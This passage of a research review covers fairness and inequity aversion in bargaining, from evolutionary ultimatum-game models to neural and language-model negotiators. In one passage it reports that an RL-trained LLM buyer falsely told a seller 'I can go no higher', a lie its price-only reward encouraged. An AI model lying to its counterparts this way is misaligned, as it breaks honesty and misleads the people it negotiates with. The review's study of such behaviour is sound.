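Vengeful players spread in such groups until they outnumber the selfish ones, which takes at least six in the group of ten. Proposers then earn less from small offers than from equal splits, so everyone offers half, nobody refuses, and both types earn the same. Huck and Oechssler extend this result to a large population divided into groups, as long as the groups split before they get too big. If the groups can grow larger, some may consist entirely of selfish players who offer and accept 5.

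The vengeful player gains only relative to the rest of its group, because each refusal lowers its own payoff by 5 units and another player's by 95. A tournament that ranked ten bargaining agents by earnings could therefore favour a vengeful agent even though a selfish one would have earned its owner more.

This advantage disappears in a larger population where partners change. Güth and Napel cite work by Ok and Vega-Redondo showing that only selfish preferences survive if players know just the distribution of types and each encounter involves a small part of the population.

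### Reputation

Players can learn something about a stranger from its past deals. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, simulated populations of 100 players, each of whom plays the ultimatum game about 50 times in each role. The players have no preferences. Each inherits an offer and an acceptance threshold, with small random changes, and has offspring in proportion to its payoff.

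Without information about past deals, both offers and thresholds fall close to zero. As in the selfish populations described earlier, thresholds can drift down while all offers are high, and low offers then become profitable. This doesn't happen in Huck and Oechssler's small groups because proposers choose their offers anew and return to equal offers as soon as enough responders would refuse a smaller share.

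Nowak and colleagues then let some of the population learn about each accepted deal. A proposer makes its usual offer unless it knows that the responder has accepted less, in which case it offers that smaller amount. Proposers also sometimes try a slightly lower offer. A responder who accepts a low offer now risks getting low offers from others later, so a high threshold helps the responder even while most offers are high. As more players learn about each deal, offers and thresholds rise to nearly half.

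A simpler version with two possible offers shows how little information this takes. Suppose the high offer is 40 units, and players who accept low offers receive 10 units less on average because some proposers find out. If some players offer and demand the high amount and the rest offer and accept the low one, the first kind takes over once it exceeds 30% of the population, compared with 40% without information. Information also prevents the slow drift towards low thresholds, because a player who offers 40 but would accept less receives only 30 on average from proposers who make high offers.

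The equal split depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' assumption that a player cannot demand more as responder than it keeps for itself as proposer, which stops successful demands from rising above half. Without this limit, a proposer who knew the responder's threshold exactly would end up giving away almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt's envy penalty imposes a similar limit.

### Why Torsell's players can do without this information

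Torsell's players never learn their partner's type and have no reputation with other players, yet the fair-minded type wins. Each player faces the same partner for 50 rounds, so the partner can adapt to what it does. Suppose a selfish player starts with a weight of 0.6 on its partner claiming 2.5 and 0.2 on each of the other claims. It claims 7.5 at first, but switches to 5 after seeing its partner claim 5 six times. Compared with claiming 2.5 throughout, a partner that keeps claiming 5 loses 15 units over those six rounds, then gains 2.5 in each of the remaining 44, or 110 in total. It comes out ahead only if the game lasts more than 12 rounds. In Kim and Lee's game, the fair player responds after the first player has made its bid, and there is no next round.

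It also matters that the players make their claims simultaneously. If a selfish player could claim 7.5 first, a fair-minded partner with an envy weight of 0.25 would do best to claim 2.5, just as a selfish partner would, because that share would still be worth 1.25 to it after the envy penalty. The partner would refuse only if its envy weight were above 0.5, and it would then lose the 2.5 units unless the first player anticipated the refusal or learned from it.

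The players also have equal positions, since both can make the same claims and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Güth and Pull (2004), in *Will Equity Evolve?*, find that a concern for equity survives only when differences in the players' positions are slight. Envy is less effective when one side has a good alternative to agreement. Suppose a selfish player gets 6 units elsewhere if bargaining fails, and its fair-minded partner gets none. The fair-minded player will accept 2.5 units however envious it is, because doing so gives it 2.5 more units and narrows the gap between the players from 6 units to 5. The selfish player therefore has no reason to claim less than 7.5.

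Finally, the selfish players in Torsell's simulations cannot plan ahead. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticise indirect evolutionary models for restricting the strategies that agents can use, usually by assuming that they play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. Torsell replaces equilibrium play with learning, but each player still makes the claim that its own preferences favour in the current round. Huck and Oechssler note that all responders have an incentive to imitate vengeful ones. A selfish player that looked further ahead could likewise insist on 5 units for as long as its partner might give way, then accept 2.5 once it was clear that the partner would not.

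## Neural network agents that divide several goods or act over time

Most of the bargaining games so far have had one sum that both players value alike, so changing the split only moves units from one player to the other. Many negotiations involve several goods that the two sides value differently, often without knowing each other's values. Both sides can then gain from a well-chosen division, and an "equal" division can mean several things. A Q-table for such a game would need an entry for every combination of goods, values and earlier offers. Researchers therefore train neural networks, which can generalise to combinations not seen in training.

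### Selfish agents that divide fruit

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two networks divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool contained up to five of each, and each agent had a private value between 0 and 10 per piece for each kind. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

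With a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent that moved first had an advantage. It could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, which the other agent had to accept or get nothing, so the game effectively became an ultimatum game. Cao and colleagues removed this advantage by drawing the limit at random, between 4 and 10 turns, for every negotiation. An agent that refuses an offer then risks having no further turn, so delay hurts both sides, as it does impatient players in the alternating-offers game.

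Under these rules, selfish agents learned to divide the pool fairly. Each received a similar proportion of what the whole pool was worth to it. Both proportions were over half because each agent kept mainly the items it valued most. The agents don't remember earlier negotiations, so they cannot reject an offer in one game to get a better one in the next, as selfish Q-learners can.

The result depends on proposals that bind the agent making them. The researchers also let agents exchange nonbinding strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning. With only these symbols, selfish agents mostly repeated a single one, and one agent or the other took everything. Their combined payoff averaged 75% of the highest possible total, about the same as the 77% they reached without communicating. When they could send both proposals and symbols, it averaged 87%.

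### A shared reward is not a fairness reward

Cao and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of both payoffs. These agents reached 93% of the highest possible total when they communicated through proposals and 99% when they used symbols, because both gained when one revealed its values to the other. The researchers call these agents prosocial, but their reward does not depend on how the total is divided.

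When agents are rewarded for their combined points, every split of a fixed sum earns the same reward, but with several goods a very unequal split can earn the most. Suppose agents A and B divide a book worth 8 points to A and 5 to B, and a hat worth 6 to A and 5 to B. Their combined points are highest, at 14, when A gets both items.

| Division | A's points | B's points | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
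| A gets both | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| A gets the book, B the hat | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| A gets the hat, B the book | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| B gets both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A shared reward is highest when A gets everything. The most equal division gives B the book, although giving B the hat instead would make B just as happy and take 2 points from A.

A compromise is to maximise the product of the two payoffs, which favours the second row. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, equivalently maximise the sum of the payoffs' logarithms, because maximising the plain total can produce very unequal outcomes. The weakness of this reward is that a responder would accept any offer that leaves both sides with something, since a failed deal pays both sides 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

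A high combined payoff is poor evidence of fairness. Agents with a shared reward reached 95% of the highest possible total even when they could not communicate. Cao and colleagues point out that one agent could earn the pair an unexpectedly high total by taking every item it values at all.

Agents with a shared reward, called prosocial agents, are also easy to exploit. In another experiment, researchers trained a selfish agent with ten others, either one or five of which were prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial ones. When the selfish agent moved first, exchanged proposals and could not tell its partners apart, it got 81 or 82% of the pool's total value to it. When it could identify each partner, it got 96% with the single prosocial agent and 100% with the group of five, which means that those five kept only items that were worthless to it.

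Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, use "prosocial" for a different reward. Their agents negotiate over which of six clauses to include in a contract, and each clause is worth between −12 and 12 points to each side. Selfish agents earn their own points, and prosocial agents do too, but only if both sides end with a positive score and no other deal would give one side more without giving the other less. Otherwise, prosocial agents receive a penalty. A deal that gives one side 11 points and the other 1 can therefore earn the full reward.

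Selfish agents scored highest with prosocial partners and lowest with selfish agents they had not trained with. Scores are given as fractions of the highest possible score, 12. Two prosocial agents that had trained together averaged 0.65 and 0.66 and agreed 96% of the time, while two selfish agents averaged 0.54 and 0.69 and agreed 88% of the time. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent averaged 0.73 and the prosocial one 0.55. When two selfish agents that had trained with different partners met, they averaged 0.42 and 0.48 and agreed only 59% of the time.

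The researchers also had 38 people negotiate with the agents. The agents scored about the same whatever their reward, from 0.57 to 0.61, but people averaged 0.62 against one of the prosocial agents and 0.39 against one of the selfish ones.

### Inequity aversion in negotiations over goods

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) add the Fehr-Schmidt penalties to the reward of a small network that negotiates in English over books, hats and balls. Each side can get up to 10 points, and both get nothing if the negotiation fails. In one example, a selfish agent takes the hat and three balls, which are worth 8 points to it, and its partner accepts two books that are worth nothing to the partner. The agent could also have got 8 points by taking the books and balls and leaving the hat, which was worth 7 to the partner. A selfish reward is the same for both deals, so even a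 small guilt weight would make the agent prefer the second. Inequity aversion can therefore increase the total points from an agreement, which is impossible when the total is fixed.

A high guilt weight, β, can also reduce the two agents' total points. If an agent has *x* points and is ahead of a partner with *y*, the formula gives x − β(x − y), which equals (1 − β)x + βy. When β is 0.5, this is half the total, so while the agent is ahead, it has the same aim as one with a shared reward. Chawla and colleagues set both α and β to 0.75, so while the agent is ahead, its partner's points count three times as much as its own. Such an agent would give up an item worth 2 points to itself even if the partner valued it at only 1, provided it stayed ahead.

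Envy can also waste points. In one of the contracts from Sunder and colleagues, a deal with two clauses gives the sides 11 and 6 points. Adding a third clause would reduce these to 5 and 4. For the side that is behind, with an α of 0.6, the first deal has a shaped reward of 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the second has 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. An envious agent would therefore hold out for a clause that harms both sides. Here it can hurt the other side within an agreement, while in the ultimatum game it can hurt the proposer only by rejecting the offer.

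Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, each against a partner that did not learn during the training. The partner was either a network that imitates people or an agent that had already trained on one of the two rewards. A negotiation failed if it reached 20 messages. Each of the six agents then negotiated with about 100 people.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Failed negotiations |
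|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | Imitator of people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Inequity-averse | Inequity-averse | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Inequity-averse | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitator of people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Selfish | Inequity-averse | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |

The imitator learned from conversations that mostly ended in agreement, so it accepts almost anything. A selfish agent that trains with it never learns that people walk away from bad deals. Inequity-averse agents avoided this problem whichever partner they trained with. People earned an average of 5.73 points against them, compared with 5.16 against selfish agents, and were more satisfied with the outcome. The two types of agent did not differ significantly in the points they earned themselves.

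The last row weakens the case for the penalties. A selfish agent trained with an uncompromising partner did about as well as the inequity-averse agents, and the people it dealt with earned more than those who dealt with any other agent. It had learned to make concessions because too many of its training negotiations failed. Part of the penalties' benefit came from making up for an unrealistically agreeable training partner, and training with a tougher partner can do the same.

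Counting only successful negotiations, the two sides together earned 12.0 to 12.7 points with the inequity-averse agents and 12.8 to 13.4 with the selfish ones. Strong guilt may have led the inequity-averse agents to make wasteful concessions. But the selfish agents failed more often, so their average probably excludes some of their hardest negotiations. When agents were tested against each other, selfish agents that had rarely met a refusal tended to exploit inequity-averse ones, but got stuck when they negotiated with other selfish agents of this kind.

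### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

If one agent picks an apple and another picks one a step later, a comparison of single rewards would find inequality in both steps. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here rᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s own reward in step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second number that sets how fast past rewards fade. The shaped reward is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with these totals in the penalties:

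uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

*Fairness over Equality* uses a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9, so an apple counts for half as much after six steps. Agents lose reward at every step until the gap has faded, and if nobody eats another apple, the total loss is about nine times the first step's penalty. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. At this rate of fading, an agent that alone eats an apple loses about 0.46 of an apple's reward to guilt, so a β of 0.05 here has roughly the same effect as a β of 0.46 in a single division. A designer therefore cannot copy weights from one-off experiments with people into a game of this kind.

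The agents play in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Selfish agents failed to keep the river clean. When all five had a guilt term, two cleaned consistently and the group collected far more apples, but envy did not help in this game. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave others nearby unpicked. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, but a single envious agent stopped the group from exhausting the apples by fining agents that picked too many.

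In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which gives the others more to eat. An envious agent can fine the agents that stay in the orchard, but this does not make cleaning itself more attractive. In Harvest, agents only need to hold back, and they learn to do so when they are fined at the moment they overpick. The fines stopped working when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. Fines also destroyed much of what the group gained in Harvest, and guilt in Cleanup worked only when most of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit the others.

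These are games about maintaining a shared resource, not bargaining games, so no agent can propose or veto a division. A fine is the nearest equivalent to a refusal, but the agent imposing it gives up much less. It loses 1 to take 50 from its target, whereas a responder who refuses 20 out of 100 units gives up 20 to take 80 from the proposer. One envious agent can police a group with such fines, but might not if punishing others required the larger sacrifice.

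A smaller test is closer to a division of goods. As in the dictator game, one agent starts with everything, in this case all the apples, and can press a button to send its uneaten apples to another agent. Selfish agents did not press the button, while agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often.

Fading totals also treat taking turns as unequal. If two agents take turns eating one apple per step, their totals always differ by about half an apple at the rate above. Xu and colleagues instead compare expected long-run payoffs, which are nearly equal in this case. The agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also use each agent's future rewards, and they value both equality and others' payoffs. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents collected more reward and shared it more equally than agents with the backward-looking penalties.

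### Agents in unequal positions

Comparing rewards directly can backfire when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* gives an example with two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays the other, who stays silent, they serve five and three years respectively. The betrayer is still worse off, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula assigns envy to the betrayer and guilt to the betrayed prisoner.

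The same thing happened in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With the usual penalties, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected all the apples. With another reward that aims at equal payoffs, the low earners targeted high earners and temporarily removed them from the game, because this narrowed the gap.

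The proposed correction measures each agent's running total against its own range so far:

adjusted total = (total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total).

In the prisoners' case, the betrayer scores 1 because it has its best possible outcome, and the betrayed prisoner scores 0, so the guilt penalty now falls on the betrayer and the envy penalty on the betrayed. The paper also gives each type of agent its own multiplier for the penalties and lets agents estimate the totals of others they cannot see. With these changes, both groups in Harvest picked apples sustainably and attacked each other less. In another game, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each is harmed when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both learned to collect only their own coins, faster than with the original penalties. The experiments tested the three changes together, so they do not show how much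 the adjusted comparison contributes.

In bargaining, the correction could hide the inequality that a designer wants to remove. Suppose a proposer has never kept more than 80 units, a responder has never received more than 20, and both have sometimes received nothing. An 80/20 split then gives both an adjusted score of 1. The range of outcomes an agent has experienced shows what it is capable of only if a weak bargaining position did not cause those outcomes.

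### What to equalise

Agents with equal abilities can also look equal by one measure and unequal by another. In one negotiation between selfish agents in Cao and colleagues' game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A pepper, a cherry and a strawberry were worth 8, 7 and 1 points to agent A, and 8, 3 and 2 points to agent B. In the last proposal, B kept four peppers and one cherry, and A got the rest.

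| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 6 | 5 |
| Points | 37 | 35 |
| Points as a share of the whole pool's value to that agent | 49% | 61% |

A is ahead by the first two measures, so an envy term would penalise B, but A is behind by the third. Points also depend on the scale each designer uses. If B's designer halved all of B's values, B would have 17.5 points and seem far behind, although its share of the pool's value would still be 61%. When values are private, an agent could gain from understating them in this way.

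A fourth possibility is for the penalties to compare how much each side gains relative to having no deal. Suppose a responder can get 40 units elsewhere if bargaining over 100 units fails, while the proposer would get nothing. With an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, the responder accepts as little as 40 units if the penalties compare total payoffs. Refusing would also bring it 40, but guilt over being ahead of the proposer makes refusing less attractive. If the penalties compare gains over no deal, the responder requires at least 56.4 units. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers have to specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but usually leave it implicit.

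In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) build this comparison into the reward of an agent that sells a used car. A language model suggests the agent's offers. The seller will take no less than $12,500 and the buyer will pay no more than $13,500, so the target is the midpoint, $13,000. No deal is worth $100 to each side. The reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains over that amount, and it turns negative if the seller gets less than its equal share.

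Because of that change of sign, the seller's reward falls from 400 at $13,000 to −390 at $12,990, which is worse than the 0 for no deal. At $12,700 it is only −100, so below the midpoint the seller gets a higher reward for a lower price. An envy penalty proportional to the gap would avoid this. The seller also follows a fixed rule on its last turn, when it drops its price to $12,600 or accepts anything better. A buyer who knew the rule could wait and take $900 of the $1,000 at stake.

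Even comparing gains requires choosing a unit. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents split 100 units. The first values each unit equally, and the second is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share. An equal split gives each agent 50 units. Equalising their utilities, each as a fraction of the most that agent could get, gives the first agent 61.8 units. Maximising the product of their utilities gives it 66.7, because the second agent gets most of its utility from its first few units. A learning algorithm cannot determine which of these splits is fair, and designers who choose differently may build agents that cannot agree.

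### When agents have different standards of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied such agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two players each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A designer who wants the largest total would train an agent to choose Bach, while one who puts enough weight on equality would train it to choose Stravinsky. Both standards are impartial, since neither favours a player because of who it is, but two agents that follow different standards get nothing.

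The researchers also tested agents in a game on a grid. Both agents benefit from collecting one kind of coin together, but one benefits more. Under the standard that penalises inequality, the agent that benefits less may occasionally take a second kind of coin for itself. In the scores below, 0 means cooperation has broken down and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two standards.

| First agent's standard | Second agent's standard | Score |
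|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Total less inequality | Total less inequality | 0.95 |
| Total less inequality | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Total less inequality | 0.12 |
| Total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Total less inequality | 0.91 |

The clash does harm only when the disadvantaged agent wants equal outcomes and its partner cares only about the total, probably because the agents punish what they take to be cheating. When the disadvantaged agent takes extra coins to even things out, its partner treats this as a breach and retaliates. When the standards are reversed, the advantaged agent would allow the extra coins, but the disadvantaged agent never takes them.

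Agents can learn incompatible habits even if nobody gives them a standard. Stastny and colleagues also trained selfish agents in repeated rounds of the concert game, with an algorithm that accounts for how each agent's behaviour affects what the other learns. Agents coordinated with the partner they had trained with, but some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate.

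An envy term in one player's reward can resolve the concert game where two group standards clash. For the player who gets 1 when both choose Bach, that outcome is worth 1 − 3α. If α is above one third, the player would rather get nothing, so both choosing Bach is no longer an equilibrium. A selfish partner then does best to choose Stravinsky but, as in the ultimatum game, has to know about the envy or learn of it from failed rounds.

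The last two rows of the table show another remedy, an agent that accepts either standard. It starts with one and picks again if its partner seems to be following the other. Replacing one rigid agent in the worst pairing with a flexible one raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it replaces. But a flexible agent always ends up following a rigid partner's standard. In the concert game, a designer whose agent insists on Stravinsky gets 2 with a flexible partner instead of 1, and one whose agent insists on Bach gets 4 instead of 2. If both designers choose to insist, their agents get nothing.

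## Language models that bargain

Large language models can haggle in ordinary sentences, so they can argue, plead and bluff as well as name a price. Their reward can still be as simple as a selfish agent's in the ultimatum game. When the negotiation ends, a program calculates the model's gain from the final price. Several research groups trained models this way in 2026.

### A buyer trained on its own gains

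Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer has a private budget *B* and the seller a private cost *C*. If the budget is higher than the cost, any price in between benefits both, and B − C is the sum they divide. For a deal at price *P*, the buyer's reward is

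(B − P)/|B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $100 and the seller's cost is $60, a price of $70 gives the buyer a reward of 0.75 and leaves the seller a quarter of the gains. The buyer gets 0 if the negotiation fails and −1 if it offers more than its budget. If the cost is higher than the budget, any deal gives the buyer a negative reward. The reward does not include the seller's gain. The simulation stops the seller from selling below cost, but only the seller model's existing tendencies determine which prices above cost it refuses.

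The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training. Its opening offers started close to its budget, and over the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower. Its offers then became so low that the seller often walked away, and deals were rarest between rounds 12 and 20. From round 20 to round 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and deals became more common again. After that, its opening offers fell again and negotiations took longer, but about 90% still succeeded.

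Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, although persistence alone could have a similar effect. In their example, a buyer with a budget of $56 opens at $10 and gets the product for $30 after telling the seller "I can go no higher". The claim was false, but a reward that depends only on the price gives the buyer no reason to be truthful.

The buyer was tested on 128 products that were not used in its training. The last two rows of the table show the deal rate multiplied by each side's share of the gains, with the gains from a deal set to 100 units.

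| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 73% | 92% |
| Buyer's share of the gains in a deal | 24% | 84% |
| Buyer's average gain per negotiation | 18 | 77 |
| Seller's average gain per negotiation | 56 | 15 |

Training raised the buyer's average gain by about 60 units per negotiation. About 19 of those units came from making more deals, and the other 41 came from the seller.

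A seller that accepts 16 units out of 100 has an envy weight α of at most 0.24. A seller with an α of 0.6 would refuse anything below 27, so the trained buyer might do much worse against people. It did worse against GPT-5.4, a stronger model it had not trained with. Only 75% of those negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 91% when an untrained GPT-5.4 was the buyer.

Liu and colleagues also instructed the seller to behave differently across negotiations. The trained buyer took 70% of the gains against a seller that begged for a higher price, 50% against one that insulted it, and only 13% against one that refused nearly every offer. Judging by the average reward, nearly nine in ten negotiations with the stubborn seller still ended in a deal. The same buyer therefore takes most of the gains from a soft seller, as a selfish proposer would, and settles for very little from a tough one, as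 a selfish responder would.

### Sellers with several buyers or several terms

In a second study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to sell. The seller talks to three buyers in separate conversations but can send only seven messages in total. The buyers are copies of the buyer from the first study, so they can already haggle. The seller's reward is its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost, capped at 1. The reward does not include the buyers' gains.

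Before training, the seller closed 36% of negotiations and earned 5% of that difference when it did. After training, it closed 83% and earned 70%. It also learned to find the buyer with the largest budget, whose share of the deals rose from 57% to 99.5%.

The 70% is not the seller's share of the gains, because the buyer's budget can differ from the list price. In one negotiation, a product that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99 sold for $32.50 to a buyer with a budget of $38.37. The seller's reward was 0.85, but the seller received $13.75, which was 70% of the $19.62 that the two could divide. The cap on the reward also protects the richest buyer a little, since the seller gets no extra reward for charging more than the list price.

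Envy protects a buyer less here, as in the ultimatum game with several responders. If the buyer in the example had refused, the seller could have turned to another buyer with a budget of $25.83.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The buyer and seller want opposite things on some terms, such as the price. On others, one side may care much more than the other, so both can gain by trading concessions. The seller's reward is its own utility from the contract, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus small penalties for invalid messages and long negotiations, and does not include the buyer's utility.

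They tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against two models not used in training. The table shows how training changed each side's utility in scenarios where the trained and untrained sellers both reached a deal.

| Seller's size and learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 |
| 31 billion, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 |
| 12 billion, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 |
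| 31 billion, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 |

At the standard learning rate, the buyer lost 88% as much as the 12-billion-parameter seller gained, and 93% as much as the 31-billion-parameter seller gained. At triple that rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, so the two sides together were better off. A seller trained only on its own utility can therefore find contracts that also increase the two sides' combined utility. But its reward, like that of Chawla and colleagues' selfish agents, is the same whether its gain comes from a better trade or at the buyer's expense.

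Each seller had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference between learning rates. At both rates, at least three-quarters of the two larger sellers' gain came from terms on which the sides want opposite things.

### What a failed deal earns

A reward for bargaining also has to assign a value to walking away. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), agents act as buyer or seller and earn points for their own share of the gains from a deal, but not for the other side's. They can also earn up to 1.5 points for valid messages and consistent offers. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both earn zero points for gains, so this part of the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid the loss.

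In one study, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first imitated transcripts of a stronger model negotiating with itself, then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the gains in most cases, and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it had started. As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model had a deal rate of 97% before imitation, 49% after it, and 99% after reinforcement learning.

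When no profitable deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. The rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5% against a model it had not trained with. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 reduced the share of negotiations in which their buyer exceeded its budget from 10% to 0.1%.

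Bergemann and colleagues argue that their reward biases the models towards closing deals. This explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter seller but not the 8-billion-parameter buyer. Against GPT-4.1, that buyer's share fell from 41% to 20% during reinforcement learning, and it closed no more deals than before. Its average gain per negotiation therefore fell by at least half, although the reward was supposed to increase it. The points for valid and consistent messages may have influenced its training more than the gains did.

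If the envy penalty had been based on both sides' actual gains, an agent that sold at a loss to a buyer who profited would have received a negative reward for ending up behind the buyer, while walking away would still have earned 0.

The value of failure also changes the acceptance threshold of an envious agent. Tabacof and Joglekar set the reward for a failed negotiation at −0.3, so that any deal would be better than none. In a division of 100 units, this corresponds to −30 units. A responder with an α of 0.6 would then accept when

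s − 0.6 × (100 − 2s) ≥ −30,

which lowers its threshold from 27.3 units to 13.6. A designer who adds an envy term to encourage refusals and a penalty to discourage failed deals may find that they largely cancel out.

### Inequity aversion without training in bargaining

Researchers have also estimated α and the guilt weight β from the choices of models not trained to bargain. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. The model divided pools of 2 to 10 units, with 100 repetitions of each version.

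The estimated α of 0.454 does not fit the model's behaviour. An α that high would make the model refuse any offer below about 24% of the pool, but it accepted almost any positive offer, even a single unit. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of at most 0.125. The small pools may have raised the estimate, since a responder that accepts 1 unit out of 3 can have any α up to 1. The estimate of β comes from the average offer, so it has the same weakness as estimates from people's offers.

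Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated the inequity-aversion weights of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from its choices in an ultimatum game, a trust game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal split or a fixed unequal one, and each player gets 10 points if the responder refuses. They estimated α at 0.035 and β at 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people who had played the same games.

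GPT-4o offered half 96% of the time, as a proposer with a β of 0.61 would, but these offers are weak evidence of guilt because an equal split can also benefit a selfish proposer. Lu and colleagues asked the model how likely the other player was to accept each unequal offer. For an 85/15 split its average answer was 36%, so a selfish proposer who believed this would expect 0.36 × 85 + 0.64 × 10 = 37 points from the unequal offer and do better with a certain 50. The same calculation favours the equal split in three of the six versions of the game, and in the other three the unequal offer would bring fewer than three extra points on average. The trust game gives better evidence of guilt, because the second player can keep most of the money and nobody can refuse. As the second player, GPT-4o shared the money 95% of the time.

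These weights do not apply to all language models. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, and both behaved almost exactly like selfish players. Lu and colleagues also cite Cook and others, who found that a model's apparent dislike of inequality depends on how the experimenter words the choice. A designer who wants an inequity-averse agent therefore cannot rely on a model's existing behavior.

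### Telling a model to be fair or greedy

Prompting is the easiest way to change how a language model bargains. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told proposers and responders to be greedy, fair or selfless. They ran 2,700 games with six models, using every combination of these instructions and five ways of reasoning before a decision. The players divided $10, and the proposer could make up to five offers.

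When both players were told to be fair, they always reached a deal, almost always on the first offer and with an equal split. Proposers told to be greedy got 60 to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70% and suggest that training the models to be cooperative keeps them from being as greedy as instructed.

Refusals may explain part of this shortfall. The 70% refers to a proposer's first offer, while the 60 to 64% describes the final split, after responders have had a chance to refuse. A responder loses nothing by refusing before the last round, because the sum does not shrink. A selfish responder could refuse the first four offers in the hope of a better one, so early refusals in this game do not show a dislike of inequality.

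In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected an analysis in which they had reported that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from a greedy strategy. An error in the analysis code had produced that result. Greedy proposers almost never departed from a greedy strategy, and chose one for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games.

The revision also tests four newer models on a smaller scale, with ten games per condition. When two greedy copies of GPT-5.2 bargained, the proposer got 47 to 48% of the money. Claude Opus 4.8 split the money equally when a greedy proposer met a fair or greedy responder, but the proposer kept about 90% when the responder was selfless. If these are final splits, they seem to depend more on the responder's behaviour than on any reluctance of the proposer to be greedy. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the four, reached a deal in as few as 30%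 of games when a selfless proposer met a fair or greedy responder.

Prompts can therefore produce equal splits between two agents that are both told to be fair, but they are less dependable as a general method. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either purely self-interested or moral, and it remained highly cooperative in both cases. Its choices did not respond to the payoffs in the way either instruction implied.

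### Fine-tuning on calculated choices

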